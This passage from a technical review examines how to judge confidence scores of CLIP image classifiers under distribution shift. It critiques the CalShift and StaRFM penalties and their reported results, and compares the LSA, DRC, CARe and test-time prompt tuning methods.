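If a user has time to check 100 of 1,000 predictions by hand, only the ranking of the confidence scores matters, since halving every score would not change which images the user checks. AUROC summarises the quality of that ranking over all possible cut-offs, while the error rate among the 900 unchecked predictions directly measures the result at this cut-off.

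Calibration matters when a decision depends on the confidence value itself. Suppose checking an image costs €1 and an undetected mistake costs €4, so checking is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake exceeds 25%. At a confidence of 0.8, the user would accept every prediction. This is right for the equal mix, where accepting has an expected loss of €0.80 per image. In the target with 90% hazy images, that loss rises to €1.12, more than the cost of checking, so the user should check every image. For this decision, accurate confidence near the 75% cut-off matters more than overall ECE.

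If the goal is only to estimate how many target predictions are right, average confidence needs to match average accuracy on the target data. Confidence errors on clear and hazy images may then cancel harmlessly.

Prediction sets suit cases where an expert makes the final choice from a shortlist. Coverage and set size both matter, since a shortlist of 39 classes saves the expert little work. If missing a particular class would cause serious harm, as with a rare tumour, the user should check the coverage of that class, because the sets can reach 90% coverage overall without ever including it.

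## Corrections proposed for CLIP, and how well they hold up

Khan and colleagues propose CalShift, which adds two penalties to CLIP's training loss to correct covariate shift and overconfidence together. Other recent methods leave CLIP frozen and use unlabelled target images to adjust its features or scores. Most of these methods reportedly improve accuracy, but the gains often seem to come from something other than the proposed mechanism. CalShift's published results also contradict one another.

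### CalShift's penalty against covariate shift

The CalShift loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_1 I(\theta)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{CMP}.$$

$\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, which in these experiments are CoOp's prompt vectors. $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which is meant to correct covariate shift, and CMP is a "confidence misalignment penalty" against overconfidence. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of these two terms, and Khan and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best for both.

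Fisher information measures how sharply a model's log-likelihood curves, on average, as its parameters change:

$$I(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p(X;\theta)}{\partial\theta^2}\right].$$

CalShift's appendix says that this quantity equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the source and target distributions. The derivation that follows shows something weaker. If $\theta$ describes the source and $\theta_q$ the target, then for small differences

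$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12(\theta_q-\theta)^{\top}I(\theta)(\theta_q-\theta),$$

so the divergence also depends on how far apart the two sets of parameters are. Suppose source inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the parameter is the mean. The Fisher information is 1. If the target is identical to the source, the divergence is 0, and if the target's mean is 2, the divergence is 2. The Fisher information is 1 in both cases, because it does not depend on the target at all. If the target includes inputs that the source never produces, the divergence is infinite while the Fisher information can stay finite.

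CLIP has no model of how likely an image is, so the meaning of $p(X;\theta)$ is also unclear. It probably stands for the class probabilities, in which case the penalty measures how sensitive the predictions are to the prompt vectors. For a classifier with two classes, the Fisher information about the score difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so one way to reduce this penalty is to make every prediction more confident, which could work against the other penalty.

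Khan and colleagues support the penalty with an upper bound on the error in use, equal to the training error plus $(I(\theta)+\log(1/\delta))/2n$ for $n$ training examples. This bound cannot hold for every target. In the cloud example, the land-use classifier has an error rate of 10% in the source and 20% in the target, and this difference remains however large $n$ becomes.

A follow-up, *StaRFM* (Khan, Syed and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to brain scans and offers a bound that does include a term for the shift. One step of the proof replaces the variance of the importance weights with the KL divergence. In an upper bound, the replacement must be at least as large as the original, but the KL divergence is never larger than this variance. For the bell curve moved by two standard deviations, the variance is 53.6 and the divergence is 2. The proof gives no reason why the other terms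 would make up the difference.

The penalty could still help as an ordinary regulariser, by keeping the prompt from overfitting to a handful of images. It would then be useful with or without covariate shift.

### CalShift's penalty against overconfidence

For an image with correct class $y$, CalShift prints the confidence penalty as

$$\mathrm{CMP}=\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y'\ne y:\;p(y')>p(y)}p(y')},$$

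which is the probability of the correct class divided by the total probability of the wrong classes that score higher. If the correct class has a probability of 0.2 and one wrong class has 0.7, the penalty is 0.29. If the correct class has 0.01 and a wrong class has 0.98, the penalty is 0.01. The more confident the mistake, the smaller the penalty. When the prediction is right, no wrong class scores higher and the formula divides by zero.

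The log loss still pushes the model towards the correct class, but the penalty as printed weakens that push. With two classes and $\lambda_2=0.4$, the penalty cancels about 75% of the push when the model gives the correct class a probability of 49%, but only 0.4% when that probability is 1%. It therefore interferes much more with the correction of narrow mistakes than of confident ones.

This is probably a misprint, because in StaRFM Khan and colleagues give a different formula under the same name:

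$$\mathrm{CMP}=\sum_{y'\ne y:\;p(y')>p(y)}\frac{p(y')}{1-p(y')}.$$

The two examples now give 2.3 and 49, so confident mistakes do get a larger penalty. But the penalty has no upper limit. If one of the few labelled images has the wrong label and the model rejects that label with 99.9% confidence, the image adds 999 to the penalty but only about 7 to the log loss, so a single bad label could dominate training. The version for brain scans applies the same ratio to the predicted label at every point of the scan, whether or not the prediction is right, so it also penalises justified confidence.

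StaRFM changes the formula for CalShift's penalty but reprints CalShift's main results on CLIP exactly. Either the original experiments already used the new formula, or the reprinted results come from a penalty that StaRFM no longer describes. Only the training code could show which is true.

### What the CalShift results show

The table gives Khan and colleagues' results for zero-shot CLIP, CoOp, and CoOp with a penalty on eight shifted test sets, all using the ViT-B/16 encoder. In the first four, the model learns from one kind of image and is tested on another. For CoOp with a penalty, the accuracy columns show results with the Fisher penalty, and the ECE columns show results with the confidence penalty.

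| Test data | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CoOp | Accuracy, penalised | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, CoOp | ECE, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.1 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.91 |
| Office-Home | 80.4 | 82.1 | 85.6 | 2.77 | 2.92 | 2.75 |
| VLCS | 81.4 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 2.89 | 3.01 | 2.84 |
| DomainNet | 54.1 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 2.44 | 4.19 | 4.05 |
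| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 4.88 | 8.40 | 8.18 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 8.34 | 15.34 | 15.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 3.51 | 3.12 | 2.95 |

The abstract claims a reduction in ECE of up to 5.82%. This is the relative change on Office-Home, where ECE falls by 0.17 points, from 2.92 to 2.75. The claimed accuracy gain of 3.5% is in percentage points. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, CoOp roughly doubles the ECE of zero-shot CLIP, and the penalty removes only 5% to 8% of that increase, so zero-shot CLIP without prompt learning is the better choice for a user who cares about calibration on these images.

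On the eleven standard datasets, the Fisher penalty raises accuracy on nine and lowers it on two. EuroSAT falls from 53.8% to 49.2% and Cars from 59.2% to 54.3%. Zero-shot CLIP is more accurate on both, at 56.5% and 63.3%. Accuracy on EuroSAT also fell in a related experiment, but the paper's text lists it among the largest improvements. The paper reports average accuracies of 71.2% without the penalty and 73.5% with it, a gain of 2.3 points. Averaging the individual results instead gives 71.3% and 73.1%, a gain of 1.7 points.

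The baselines are a bigger problem. Zero-shot CLIP averages 69.3% accuracy in CalShift's comparison, the same as Farina and colleagues report when they test only on the half of the classes that have labelled images. But on that half they report 82.7% for CoOp, while CalShift reports only 71.2%. Their figures for the other half don't match CalShift's either. If CalShift did test on the labelled classes, its CoOp with the Fisher penalty is still about nine points less accurate than Farina and colleagues' plain CoOp.

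On ImageNet, CalShift's figures are instead higher than those in other papers. It reports 83.7% for CoOp with 16 images per class and 88.0% with the Fisher penalty. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists CoOp at 71.5% with the same encoder and number of images. The 88.0% is also higher than the 86.8% that Wortsman and colleagues reached with a larger CLIP model fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set. Testing on half the classes, which is an easier task, probably doesn't explain the gap, since it seems to raise zero-shot CLIP only from about 68% to 72%. CalShift also reports 79.5% for CoOp with no labelled images, which is more than with one or two per class, even though CoOp has nothing to learn from without them.

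The results on the four shifted versions of ImageNet are more credible, because CoOp's accuracies there match those Seol and colleagues list. On these sets, the Fisher penalty raises mean accuracy from 59.3% to 60.4%. CLAP, the penalised linear probe described earlier, reached 60.0% with the same encoder and 16 photographs per class.

CalShift's calibration results also differ between experiments in the paper, even when the settings are identical. The table below lists the ECE that Khan and colleagues report in each experiment. UCF101 contains images of human actions.

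| Setting and experiment | Flowers | Food | UCF101 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, main comparison | 2.96 | 3.35 | 3.08 | 3.06 |
| No penalty, search for the best weight | 6.27 | 5.69 | 5.21 | 4.13 |
| Confidence penalty only, test of each penalty alone | 2.88 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Confidence penalty only, search for the best weight | 3.16 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.92 |

The confidence penalty halves ECE on Flowers in the search for the best weight. But when each penalty is tested alone, the confidence penalty raises average ECE over the eleven datasets from 3.16 to 3.24, while the Fisher penalty, which is supposed to address covariate shift, lowers it to 3.10. The two ECE values reported for plain CoOp on Flowers differ by 3.3 points, far more than any improvement in the main comparison.

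StaRFM reports ImageNet results for more prompt-learning methods, but its CoOp baselines differ from CalShift's for the same setting. With one image per class, the Fisher penalty improves all five methods by 1.3 to 2.9 points. With 16 images, CoOp gains 1.6 points and CoCoOp 0.7, but MaPLe, KgCoOp and ProDA lose 0.6 to 0.8. The benefit shrinks with more data, as one would expect from ordinary regularisation, and disappears sooner for methods that already restrict the prompt in other ways. The confidence penalty usually lowers ECE, by at most about 0.4 points, but raises it in five of thirty comparisons.

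StaRFM claims in its abstract to reduce ECE by 28% on the vision datasets, but it reports an average relative reduction of 5.7% on the eleven standard ones. The 28% matches an experiment on brain tumours, where ECE fell from 8.6 to 6.2 points, although another table gives 8.1 for the same method.

The penalties may still help, but a convincing test would compare CoOp with and without each penalty on the same images, repeat the comparison for several random samples, and include a simpler regulariser.

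### Estimating class rates from a stream

Methods that use unlabelled target images can adapt to the actual target, unlike the CalShift loss as printed. Han and colleagues treat the pre-training distribution as the source and assume that label shift is the main problem, a claim discussed earlier. Their method, Label Shift Aware adaptation (LSA), handles images that arrive one at a time.

For each new image, LSA stores the class probabilities from frozen CLIP and estimates the target's class rates from all the stored probabilities by expectation maximisation. It assumes that all $C$ classes were equally common in the source, so the source rates cancel from the formula. After $t$ of $N$ images, each round updates the estimated rate of class $j$ to

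$$\pi_j=\lambda_t\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_{ij}+(1-\lambda_t)\,a_j,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac tN\lambda_0,$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the corrected probability that image $i$ belongs to class $j$, and $a_j$ is a rate assumed in advance. The assumed rates keep the estimate stable while there are few images, and the data count for more as the stream continues. One practical difficulty is that $\lambda_t$ depends on $N$, so the user has to know how many images will arrive.

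LSA then divides each class's probability by its estimated rate and renormalises, whereas the rule for label shift given earlier multiplies. In the forest example, where 90% of target images show forest, multiplying gives forest a probability of 97% for a dark image and 69% for a light one. Dividing gives 31% and 3%, so the printed rule would predict pasture every time and be right for 10% of images instead of 90%.

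Dividing suits balanced test sets on which CLIP predicts some class names too often, which may explain LSA's gain on ImageNet, as suggested earlier. Many other standard test sets have equal or similar numbers of images in each class. Averaged over thirteen datasets, LSA raised accuracy from 66.0% to 67.3% with ViT-B/16 and from 55.6% to 58.2% with ResNet-50. The largest gain was on EuroSAT with ResNet-50, from 31.6% to 40.3%. Adding LSA to OnZeta, an earlier method for image streams, gave averages of 67.9% with ViT-B/16 and 58.8% with ResNet-50. The averages come from five random orders of each stream, which is a useful check because early predictions rely on few images.

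The main results include no stream with deliberately skewed class rates. Han and colleagues designed LSA for such streams, and these are the streams on which dividing and multiplying would lead to opposite results.

### Recentering the image features

Seol and colleagues correct the image features as well as the scores. Their method, DRC, starts from a set of unlabelled target images and keeps CLIP frozen. It reduces the embeddings to 16 dimensions and fits a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped groups. For an image with embedding $f$, DRC computes the probability $q_k$ that it belongs to each group $k$, and subtracts a weighted average of the group means $m_k$:

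$$\hat f=\frac{f-\beta\sum_k q_k m_k}{\big\|f-\beta\sum_k q_k m_k\big\|}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. If an image belongs to one group with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, DRC mixes their means in that proportion. An earlier method, UMFC, subtracts the mean of a single group, so a tiny change in an image near the border between two groups can change which mean it subtracts.

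The group means are meant to capture the style of the images, such as the look of a pencil drawing, but nothing in the mixture separates style from class. All EuroSAT images come from satellites, so the groups could well correspond to forests, rivers and towns. Subtracting a group's mean would then remove some of what identifies the class.

DRC next corrects CLIP's preference for certain class names. It estimates the preference $\pi_c$ for each class by averaging the predicted probabilities over the unlabelled images, giving each image the weight $1-H/\log C$, where $H$ is the entropy of its prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, an image predicted 50:50 gets no weight, and one predicted 90:10 gets 0.53. DRC then subtracts $\log\pi_c$ from each class's score. This divides the class probability by $\pi_c$ before renormalising, which is the same operation as in LSA with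 a different justification.

With ViT-B/16, DRC raises average accuracy on ten datasets from 64.6% to 68.7%. Correcting the class preference alone gives 68.4%, and recentering alone gives 67.0%. These gains of 3.8 and 2.4 points add up to more than the combined gain of 4.1, so the two steps seem to correct largely the same error.

The algebra suggests why. With only one group, and before rescaling to length one, recentering changes the cosine similarity with the class text $t_c$ from $f\cdot t_c$ to

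$$f\cdot t_c-\beta\,m\cdot t_c.$$

The subtracted term is $\beta$ times the average similarity between the target images and the text for class $c$, so it depends on the class but not on the image. If target images have an average similarity of 0.25 with "forest" and 0.23 with "river", recentering with $\beta=1$ lowers the score of "forest" by 2 relative to "river" at CLIP's usual scale of 100. Much of the apparent correction for covariate shift may therefore be a correction of CLIP's bias toward certain classes. DRC differs from UMFC's hard assignment by weighting several groups, which adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

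Rescaling can also affect confidence. If the mean embedding has a squared length of 0.6, subtracting it leaves vectors with an average squared length of 0.4. Rescaling them to length one multiplies the differences between class scores by about 1.6. In the example with dog, cat and fox, this would raise the confidence in "dog" from 88% to 96%. Seol and colleagues report only accuracy, so DRC's effect on calibration is unknown.

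DRC's accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet fits the view that it works best when classes are equally common. It raises accuracy by 2.0 points on ImageNet-V2 and 3.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, which have the same or nearly the same number of images in every class. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where class sizes vary a lot, accuracy rises by 0.5 points and falls by 0.2 points, respectively. Other differences between these test sets could also explain the pattern.

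The method requires no training, but it does use labels. Seol and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of groups by accuracy on each dataset's labelled validation images. For the ImageNet tests, they chose both settings on the ImageNet validation set and reused them for the shifted versions. A user without labels would have to guess both settings.

A user who can label a few images could train on them instead of using DRC. The table compares DRC's ResNet-50 accuracy with that of the linear probe from *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, which started from the class texts and learned from one labelled image per class.

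| Dataset | Probe, one labelled image per class | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 55.6% | 44.8% |
| Flowers | 79.6% | 66.3% |
| Aircraft | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| Cars | 55.2% | 59.7% |
| Pets | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Food | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.9% | 62.1% |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different class texts and DRC had access to validation labels, but the pattern is clear. One label per class helps more than DRC on satellite images and flowers, where CLIP lacks information about the task. DRC does better on the datasets where the probe trained on one label per class did worse than zero-shot CLIP. The two approaches could be combined, since DRC could in principle also adjust the scores of a classifier trained on a few labels.

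### Changing how similarity is measured

*Covariance-Aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh et al., 2026) argues that cosine similarity is part of the problem. It treats all directions of the embedding space alike, but CLIP's embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, one of the 512 directions accounts for 56% to 65% of the total variance. Differences in such a direction can dominate the similarity scores even if they have little to do with the class.

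In a small example, two equally common classes have means that differ by one unit in each of two directions, and images within each class have a variance of 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A classifier that gives both directions equal weight is wrong 38% of the time. Dividing each direction's weight by the variance in that direction reduces the error rate to 30%, the lowest possible.

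Their method, CARe, adds up a matrix $G=\sum_i f_if_i^{\top}$ as images arrive, and computes

$$M=(G+\gamma I)^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ a positive constant. It then compares the image embedding $f$ with a class embedding $w_k$ by the cosine similarity of $Mf$ and $Mw_k$. Multiplying by $M$ shrinks the directions in which the images seen so far have large values. The constant $\gamma$ is necessary because, with fewer than 512 images, some directions have not appeared at all and $G$ has no inverse. A very large $\gamma$ turns the score back into ordinary cosine similarity.

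CARe also builds the class embeddings from the stream, using zero-shot CLIP's predictions. If CLIP consistently confuses two classes, the new embeddings will probably contain the same error. To guard against this, CARe mixes its score with the zero-shot score and gives more weight to the one with lower entropy. This helps only if the more confident prediction is usually the better one, which is doubtful after a shift that makes CLIP overconfident.

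Tamang and colleagues prove that the correction can matter more when variance is uneven. If classes share a covariance matrix $S$ whose largest eigenvalue is $\kappa$ times its smallest, the angle $\theta$ between the uncorrected and the best direction for separating two classes can be as large as

$$\cos\theta=\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa=1$ the angle is always zero, and for $\kappa=9$ it is 53 degrees in the worst case. The theorem concerns the direction, not the error rate.

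The theorem also assumes knowledge of $S$, the variation within classes, which nobody can compute without labels. CARe uses $G$ instead, which on average combines three things:

$$G\;\propto\;S+\bar\mu\bar\mu^{\top}+S_B.$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the mean embedding of all images and $S_B$ describes how far the class means lie from it. Shrinking the shared mean is probably harmless and is similar to DRC, which subtracts it. Shrinking $S_B$ can be harmful because $S_B$ contains the differences between classes. If images within each class vary equally in every direction, cosine similarity needs no correction for variance, but CARe would still shrink the directions that separate the classes best. Tamang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and do not claim that $G$ approximates $S$.

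In the paper's experiments, CARe outperformed the same method with ordinary cosine similarity on both standard and fine-grained shifts, using two image encoders. The gains were largest where the embeddings varied most unevenly and disappeared as the variation became even. This pattern supports the proposed mechanism better than a higher average alone would, but it does not separate the benefit of shrinking the shared mean from that of correcting the variation within classes. CARe also does not adjust for class rates, so it does not correct label shift.

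### Different shifts favour different methods

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) fits a new prompt to each unlabelled test image. It makes altered copies of the image and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of CLIP's predictions. DiffTPT adds copies made by an image generator. Both methods are slow because they need gradient steps for every image. Seol and colleagues compare them with UMFC and DRC, taking the results for CLIP, CoOp, TPT and DiffTPT from earlier papers. The table gives accuracy in percent with ViT-B/16, and the last column is an average over ten datasets that include EuroSAT. CoOp learned its prompt from 16 ImageNet photographs per class.

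| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | EuroSAT | Ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 61.9 | 48.2 | 77.7 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 64.6 |
| CoOp | 64.2 | 48.0 | 75.2 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| TPT | 63.5 | 47.9 | 77.1 | 54.8 | 42.4 | 65.1 |
| DiffTPT | 65.1 | 46.8 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 43.1 | 65.5 |
| UMFC | 62.0 | 48.8 | 78.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 66.0 |
| DRC | 63.8 | 52.1 | 78.1 | 49.7 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

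No method is best on every dataset. TPT and DiffTPT gain about five points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A but lose seven or eight on EuroSAT. DRC gains 11 points on EuroSAT and nothing on ImageNet-A. A likely reason is that all the images in EuroSAT or ImageNet-Sketch share an unusual appearance, which statistics over many images can capture. The photographs in ImageNet-A are difficult in different ways, so treating each image separately works better there.

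The baseline matters as much as the method in such comparisons. Zero-shot CLIP reaches 50.4% on EuroSAT in this table but 41.4% in the experiments of Han and colleagues with the same encoder, and most of that difference probably comes from the wording of the class texts. Their corrected accuracy of 45.6% is still lower than the uncorrected accuracy in this table.
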